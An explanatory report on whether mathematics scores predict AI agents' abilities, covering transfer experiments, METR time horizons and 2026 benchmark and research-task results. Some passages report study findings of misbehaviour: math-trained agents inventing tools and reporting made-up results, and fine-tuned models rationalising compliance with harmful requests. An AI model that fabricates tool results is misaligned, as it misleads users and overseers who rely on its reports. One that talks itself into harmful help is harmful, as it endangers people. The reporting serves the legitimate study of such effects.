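A regulator deciding which of the current leading models needs the closest scrutiny should give little weight to small differences in mathematics scores. If three models score 91%, 93% and 94%, their order is almost no help in predicting which is the most capable agent. A model that scores 40% is probably weaker at long tasks too, unless its developer concentrated on agents, as Zhipu did with GLM-4.5. When the decision matters, it is safer to test the agentic skill directly. For cases where that is too expensive, *PACE* (2026) proposes picking individual questions from cheaper tests of the same skills, such as planning, writing code and checking work, instead of relying on a whole benchmark's score.

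A forecast over several years covers a wider range of ability, so the correlation across all models is the relevant one. The time trend is useful here, because a forecaster wants to know what models will be able to do by a certain date and doesn't need to know why their scores rise together. But a mathematics score is useful only if it improves on a forecast that uses the date alone, which is already fairly good. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), release date alone put 63% of pairs of AI systems in the right order, averaged over benchmarks. On eight newer benchmarks, it explained 35% of the differences between systems.

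Scores on other tests can improve predictions considerably. In Zhu's analysis, release date and other basic facts about each model explained 46% of the variation in scores on the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. The average score on the eleven benchmarks other than the one being predicted explained 77%. Those eleven included the other three work benchmarks, so a single mathematics test would probably help less.

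A mathematics score adds most to a forecast when it is well above what the model's release date would suggest. Suppose a new model is two standard deviations above the trend in mathematics. If the partial correlation is 0.17, as in the first illustration, a forecaster should expect the model to be only a third of a standard deviation above the trend in agentic work. If the correlation were 0.71, as Krakauer found between non-agentic tests, the forecaster should expect 1.4 standard deviations.

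## Whether training on mathematics improves planning and other skills

To test whether training on mathematics improves a model's other skills, researchers train a model only on mathematics and compare its scores on other tasks before and after. These experiments can show whether the training causes an improvement, which a correlation cannot show even after adjustment for release date and model size. Most of them use open models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

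The studies mainly use two training methods. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The other is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model.

### The Transferability Index

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and compared each with the model its developers had started from. It used four benchmarks in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, and four in tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

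To measure how far a mathematics gain carried over, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is

(new score − old score) / old score.

The index is the average relative gain on one of the non-mathematical groups, as a percentage of the average relative gain on mathematics. If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and other reasoning scores by 10%, the index is 20%. A negative index means the other scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

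Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently transfers better than fine-tuning. Their results mostly support this for tasks that need little reasoning. All nine fine-tuned models with a published index got worse at these tasks, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning improved. The pattern is much weaker for other kinds of reasoning. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models had a positive index, and one model trained by reinforcement learning had a lower index (10%) than all eight.

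The two groups also had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as finished assistants, while all six of the others began as base models. An assistant's scores can fall further in training because they start higher. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80% on an instruction-following test as an assistant but only 47% as a base model.

### One model trained in two ways

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they used step-by-step solutions generated by a larger Qwen model and kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used only the final answers.

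| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
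| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the model improved on all 12 benchmarks. Its relative gains averaged 176% in mathematics (328%, 309%, 45% and 21%) and 148% on the other reasoning tests (35%, 37%, 511% and 7%). Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of 84%, close to the published 79.6%.

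Most of this comes from the 511% gain on ACPBench, the planning test. Without ACPBench, the average gain on other reasoning is 26% and the index falls to 15%. For the fine-tuned model, the formula gives about 86% with ACPBench and roughly zero without it. The published figure, which includes ACPBench, is 68.6%.

The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. In a second version of the fine-tuning experiment, the larger model wrote its solutions with its thinking mode switched off. AIME 2024 rose by only three points, but the index was 741.5%, because the formula divided the same large planning gain by a small gain in mathematics. The individual scores are a better guide than the index or the published group averages, one of which is wrong (it is given as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0).

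### Planning ability or answer format

ACPBench consists of questions about classical planning problems, such as which actions are possible in a given situation or what will be true after an action. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions. These have four options each, so a model that couldn't plan should still have scored about 25% by guessing, well above 10.7%. Another base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.3%. Such low scores suggest that the models' answers weren't in a format the scoring program could read.

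A repeat of the experiment supports this explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and the same collection of mathematics problems, but in their test set-up the model scored 54.3% on ACPBench before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1% and fine-tuning to 61.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore probably improved planning by closer to 12 points than 55. Applying the index to their scores, with one different mathematics benchmark, gives about 20% for reinforcement learning and 2% for fine-tuning.

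A gain of 12 points would still matter, and results on BoxNet, a puzzle about planning how to move boxes, give it some support. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. However, when Cheng and colleagues gave the same training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, its ACPBench score fell from 69.3% to 65.0% and its BoxNet score from 9.1% to 7.3%. Gemma had improved by only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so there was little mathematical improvement to transfer to planning.

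Neither planning test requires a model to act and respond to the results. On ToolUse, a test of calling software tools, the Qwen model's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% after reinforcement learning, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. With the same mathematics problems and training method, planning and tool use moved in opposite directions in each model, and the skill that improved differed between the two models.

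### Losses after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reduced the Qwen model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning by more than half. Huan and colleagues attribute this to drift, meaning that fine-tuning changed how the model represents and produces text on subjects well beyond mathematics.

The researchers first measured how much the model's internal activity drifted during training. They summarised the activity in each layer with two principal components, averaged the results, and calculated how far the average moved. On mathematics questions it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning. But on the tasks where fine-tuning lowered scores most, it moved almost the same distance after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after fine-tuning (38.2). For the model fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, it moved 113.7 units on those tasks, yet that model's scores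 fell less, so drift measured this way does not explain the losses.

A comparison of the models' outputs fits the explanation better. KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to each possible next token, and is zero if those probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on solutions without long reasoning. Reinforcement learning changes outputs less because it trains the model on text the model already tends to produce, while fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's text.

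In one example, a user asked for a resignation email and wanted the model to repeat the request first. The model trained by reinforcement learning did both. The fine-tuned model debated the instructions, repeated itself for 3,120 tokens, and stopped without writing the email. This habit could account for some of the lowest scores. HaluEval asks a model to tell true content from false, so a score of 2.3% is more likely to reflect missing or unreadable answers than ignorance. The fine-tuned model may have kept its knowledge, but being unable to stop deliberating would still make it a poor agent.

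Reinforcement learning can also weaken some skills. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, it lowered the Qwen model's instruction-following score from 66.2% to 59.6% and its accuracy on a test of when to refuse requests from 74.0% to 66.3%.

### Why the same training helps one task and hurts another

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning makes the strategies that succeed in training more likely. The change carries over to a new task to the extent that the model represents the task as similar to the training problems. In the limiting case, the model uses only the strategies that training favoured, in the same proportions as before. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new task is then

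P(strategy is favoured and works) / P(strategy is favoured),

where both probabilities come from the model before training.

Suppose a model approaches a new task by guessing 50% of the time, searching 30% and working backwards 20%. Suppose also that mathematics training stops it from guessing and leaves the ratio of searching to working backwards unchanged. If only working backwards solves the new task, the chance that the model chooses it doubles from 20% to 40% (0.2 divided by 0.5). If the task needs a quick guess, the chance of success falls from 50% to zero.

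The Qwen model's solutions show a shift of this kind. Across 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, and others may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts, so the experiment doesn't settle whether training only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has.

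### Longer training and better solutions

Fine-tuning on mathematics improves other skills more when it lasts longer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had. When they continued for eight passes, many of the other scores fell at first, recovered, and ended above their starting points. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

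The results also depended on the quality of the solutions and the size of the model. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained on the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the programming score fell to 20.4% and even the mathematics score fell slightly. With the long solutions, a model with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, while one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse on every benchmark and kept writing overlong answers.

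In a separate comparison with the same problems and number of training updates, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks. This undermines the claim that gains in mathematics carry over to other skills only with reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing.

Earlier work also found that long solutions transfer better than short ones. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) added short solutions to the general training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its GSM8K score rose from 40.7% to 72.4%, but it scored lower on most of eight general reasoning tests. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 817 long solutions made relative gains of about 10% on graduate-level science questions and 12%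 on logic questions.

Training on long solutions can also make a model less safe. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often, even though the training data was purely mathematical. Rule-based checks found that the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning justified helping, for instance by supposing an educational purpose, in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning raised the figure to only 31.0%. Mathematics training can therefore change a model's tendency to do harm as well as its ability.

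### Tests with agents that act over many steps

Far fewer experiments test mathematics-trained models as agents. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then tested it in two text-based environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks, and in WebShop, it finds and buys a product that fits a description. They also trained another version on both mathematics and three puzzle games, with a reward for each good move.

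| Training | AIME 2024 | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial credit | WebShop full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 19.1% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games | 22.5% | 16.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |

Mathematics training improved the model's performance on ALFWorld, though it remained poor. In WebShop, the model earned more partial credit but did not complete more tasks. Some of the improvement may again come from learning to respond in a usable form. Before training, the model scored 7.0% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, which suggests that it often failed to format its answers correctly. A model with that problem would probably struggle to issue valid commands as well. Adding games to the training nearly doubled the partial credit in WebShop, so the mathematics problems had not provided all the useful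 practice.

Mathematics training had a harmful side effect in another experiment, which tested what agents do when they lack the right tool for a job. They should say so, but some invent a tool and report made-up results. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that each required one of 296 tools, none of which was available. As reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised a model's mathematics score, it also made the model more likely to invent tools or misuse irrelevant ones.

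Training on tool use also made false tool calls more common. When Yin and colleagues trained a model to reason before using tools, the rate at which it called tools when none were available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%. The model that reasoned first also improved at real tool calls, from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate test, so a model can score higher on tool use while becoming more likely to act when it should stop.

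Some developers combine mathematics with tool use from the start. Microsoft trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with access to Python, and *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also did well at other tasks involving tools. This is weaker evidence that training on mathematics itself transfers to other skills, because the model had also practised writing commands and reading the results.

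### From code, games and agent work to mathematics

Training on other subjects can also improve mathematics. When Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions instead of mathematical ones, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% it reached with mathematics data. Training on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the score to 41.7%. Countdown requires little mathematical knowledge, so the model probably learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails.

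Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles had smaller effects. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on seven kinds of puzzle raised an average mathematics score from 44.5% to 48.2%, while training on zebra puzzles alone lowered it slightly. The AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other fields raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests much more than on the AIME and LiveCodeBench.

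The results are different when adding data on one subject to a model's initial training means including less on others. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, removing one kind of data at a time and replacing it with more of the others. Including standalone computer code lowered mathematics scores by 14.4% overall. Including mathematics raised competitive programming scores by up to 37.1%, but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.3%. Because each kind of data took the place of others, these results don't show that learning to program damages a model's mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also found that text mixing code with explanations was more helpful than code alone.

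There is less evidence on whether agent training improves mathematical ability. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 software and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, and on a test of building whole systems it completed five of 20 projects, up from one. They did not test the model on mathematics.

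Transfer can run in both directions, so a rise in a model's mathematics score may not come from mathematics training. Training a model mainly on code could raise both its mathematics and programming scores, and someone who saw only the scores might credit mathematics training for the gains.

### How far small-model results reach

Transfer from mathematics to other skills could be stronger or weaker in larger models. The comparison by Ren, Wang and colleagues suggests that more capable models learn more general habits from the same solutions, so a gain in mathematics might transfer more fully in a frontier model than in a 14-billion-parameter one. But some of the small models' gains came from learning to answer questions or issue commands, which they had often barely practiced before. Frontier models have already learned this, so their gains could be smaller.

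The Kimi experiment is the only one of these at close to frontier scale, and it shows how agent training can teach a thoroughness that mathematics training may not. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt before agent training passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases Mehta and colleagues examined, the model usually knew how to do the work but overlooked a requirement, broke something that had worked before, or tested only the cases its own code could handle. Training a model to produce one correct number does little to reward keeping track of 20 separate requirements.

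*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agent training carried over better to unfamiliar environments when the training environments required complex planning and gave the model a lot of information about their current state. Mathematics problems can require complex planning but have no changing state.

For now, the best estimate of what mathematics training alone does comes from the repeat of the Qwen experiment. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 19 points, its planning score by 12, its programming score by 6 and its science score by 5, but lowered its tool-use score by 8. A developer that sees a similar jump in mathematics should expect some improvement on other reasoning questions, but would need to test the model as an agent to know whether it had become better or worse at agentic tasks.

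## Mathematics compared with long tasks and computer use

A model can excel at mathematics and still be a poor agent, because long computer tasks require skills that mathematics problems barely use. Time horizons allow a rough comparison because they measure the difficulty of both kinds of work by how long it takes people.

### Skills that mathematics problems leave out

Suppose an agent has to file an employee's travel expenses on a company website. It needs perception to find the right boxes on the screen. It also has to keep track of a changing state, since the last few entries may be gone if the site logs it out halfway. If it attaches the wrong receipt, it has to notice and fix the error before submitting the claim. The goal may be unclear too, if the employee never said whether dinner with a former colleague counts as business.

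A mathematics problem usually comes as text, stays the same while the model works, and has one right answer. Error recovery is the skill it tests best, because a model often has to abandon a failing approach.

Some tasks also depend on information that reasoning can't supply. In an example from Epoch AI, a model can write a fluent email reply to a job enquiry, but it doesn't know whether the person it is replying for wants the job or when they are free to talk.

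Tests of long tasks also leave out much of this. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

### How small errors add up

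Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 200 steps, the probability is about 13%.

If the agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect.

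An agent can't repair every error. Suppose that it makes an error on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task. A quarter of these errors are irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and it repairs 90% of the others. Then 0.325% of steps go wrong permanently, and it completes the task 72% of the time. With the same error rate and skill at spotting errors, it would succeed 90% of the time in mathematics, where it can always cross out a bad step.

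An agent that has misunderstood a task will keep making related mistakes, so real errors aren't independent. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if the chances of success at each step did multiply, the success rate should fall exponentially as tasks get longer, rather than along the logistic curve that METR uses. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the exponential curve predicts a success rate of 0.4% on eight-hour tasks, while a logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 11%.

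The two curves give closer estimates for short tasks. The exponential curve puts this model's 80% horizon at 19 minutes, and the logistic one puts it at 15. Epoch AI reports that the best model in METR's original study had horizons of about one hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the logistic curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of less than a minute, though METR has too little data at that level to test the prediction. A company that needs an agent to be right almost every time can therefore rely on it only for tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

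### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons in several fields from existing test results. It used nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t follows the usual logistic curve, with an allowance for guessing:

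p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/H)^β).

H is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR set c, the chance of guessing correctly, to 1/n for questions with n options, 1/1,000 for AIME questions, and zero for other open-answer questions.

METR estimated both H and β where results were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR set β to the typical slope from its own software tasks, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then searched for the H that reproduced the score.

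Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and half take 40. With that slope, a model with a 20-minute horizon should solve 64% of the short tasks and 36% of the long ones, so an overall score of 50% implies a horizon of 20 minutes. A score of 90% would imply about five hours, even though no task takes longer than 40 minutes. Horizons for models that score very high on a benchmark are therefore extrapolations, and METR warns that they can be far off.

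Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on a practice version of the AIME was doubling about every three months, compared with about every four months for the software tasks. At those rates, mathematics horizons would grow 16-fold in a year and software horizons eightfold.

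Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than the others, at a few minutes or less, but were growing about as fast. They were measured on OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots, and WebArena, where it uses websites. At one doubling every four months, horizons take 21 months to grow 40-fold and 27 months to grow 100-fold, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

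Perception seems to explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written an accurate plan. METR suggests that poor clicking tools may have held models back, but notes that this might not explain the low scores on WebArena, where agents could read a page's structure as text.

Length alone doesn't make a task hard. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects the drop is small because questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer, and it excluded video from its main comparison for this reason.

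### Where the human times came from

METR had no measured human times for the AIME, so it estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 questions, with the longest taking five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise by a constant ratio from one question to the next, the first takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24. METR then adjusted for the chance of failure, estimating that a strong contestant, one who gets about ten questions right, has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. Dividing 24 minutes by 0.10 gives the last question a rating of about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

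The reason for this adjustment is that if nine out of ten people fail at a question, the time the tenth person takes understates how hard it is. But the longest AIME times depend heavily on the assumed success rates, and METR acknowledges that times based on top contestants would be shorter.

Other human times were also rough estimates. For the MATH dataset, one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. For competitive programming, Kwa used his approximate times on practice problems for job interviews. The OSWorld times came from the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for a human success rate of 72%.

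Errors this large could easily change the order of mathematics, science and software, whose horizons were close together, but they are less likely to explain the gap with computer use. If the AIME times were four times too long, a 50-fold gap would still be more than 12-fold after correction.

Equal time horizons in mathematics and software can also reflect different skills, because a horizon measures tasks only by how long they take people. A 100-minute mathematics problem may depend on one idea that takes a person 90 minutes to find, while a 100-minute software task may consist of 50 easy actions that have to fit together.

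METR also points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Real work in the same field is probably harder for models.

### Time horizons and OSWorld in 2026

METR's software horizons have since grown from about 100 minutes to about a working week. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

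METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer tasks. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Cotra had thought there was only a 20% chance of passing that level.

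The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 40 hours, the range would be 17 to 92 hours.

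Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If computer use follows the same pattern, its 50-fold gap in 2025 overstated how far behind it was, because part of the gap fell between 2 and 30 minutes.

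AI models have also become much better at using computers. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best AI system scored 42.5% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73% and took a median of about 112 seconds per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, where Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, which suggests that the new tasks are much longer than the original ones.

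Whether computer use was two years behind software depends on how long the new tasks take people. If they take 30 minutes, a score of 72.6% implies a horizon of about 90 minutes, assuming METR's usual slope. Software horizons reached 90 minutes in spring 2025, so computer use was about a year and a half behind when Astra reached that level in 2026. If the tasks take only 10 minutes, the horizon is about 30 minutes and the lag is about two years. METR's two-year estimate was therefore about right or somewhat too long.

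On either assumption, computer use has passed or nearly reached some of the horizons that mathematics and software had in early 2025, but it still trails both fields because they have also improved. A horizon of 30 to 90 minutes is roughly 25 to 80 times shorter than a working week.

### Late-2026 scores side by side

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports success rates for research tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents.

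| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Exact answer to a research-level problem | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Completing a task on a desktop computer | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A change the maintainer would accept | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 human hours | Finishing without human help | 46% (OpenAI's agents) |
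| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 human hours | Finishing without human help | 35% (OpenAI's agents) |

The percentages depend on how hard each test's designers made its tasks, so they don't show that AI is twice as good at mathematics as at software. Under the formula behind the ECI, for example, a model with a capability of 160 should score 95% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and 50% on one with a difficulty of 160, if both have a slope of 0.1.

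The tests are also graded by different standards. A mathematics answer earns full marks if the number is right, even if the reasoning is clumsy, while a maintainer may reject working code because it will be hard to change later. A percentage is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, partly because some lacked the right expertise or gave up, so 46% on tasks of two to four hours isn't obviously poor.

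Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices use a common scale, which allows a fairer comparison. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. That three-point gap equals less than three months of progress at the recent pace.

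High general capability scores don't guarantee good work at a real job either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are particularly useful because they come from real work, and they show how uneven agents can be within a single field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A mathematics score can't predict both figures, since the company's agents had the same mathematical ability on both kinds of task.

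The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

These four percentages are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon. If the typical task in each band takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means), a logistic curve through the March figures has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October curve has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is one doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. METR (2026) gives a formula for converting the horizon to other success rates:

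horizon at success rate p = H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% success, this gives a task length of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The length of task the agents could finish about half the time grew a lot, but the length they could finish 80% of the time hardly changed. Both 80% figures are rough, because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the 80% horizons that the companies' models would achieve on METR's tasks. The results were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

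Part of this difference is due to how each side measures human time. METR's times are for people new to a project, while a researcher who knows the code well would do the same work faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take METR's testers six. That could explain a factor of about three, but is unlikely to explain the full factor of 33. Some of the tasks that staff give agents may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate however capable the agents are. The rest of the gap is probably because the staff's tasks involve missing context and unclear goals, while METR's tasks don't.

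In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because it only has to complete some of the longer tasks, not complete them reliably.

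### Does progress in mathematics foretell progress in AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks AI will advance in AI research much as it has in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

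This argument works only if AI research shares the features of mathematics that made fast progress possible. Much of AI research does, since a program can check whether code runs and whether a change improves a model's test results. But reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

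METR's November update included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers had similar complaints about their agents' research judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

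Mistakes can also be easier to find in mathematics. OpenAI released a set of mathematical manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The company might not discover a mistaken idea about how to train a large model until after it had paid for the training run.

The best evidence for Patel's forecast comes from AI companies. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic figures that The Rundown AI cites. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

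METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos.

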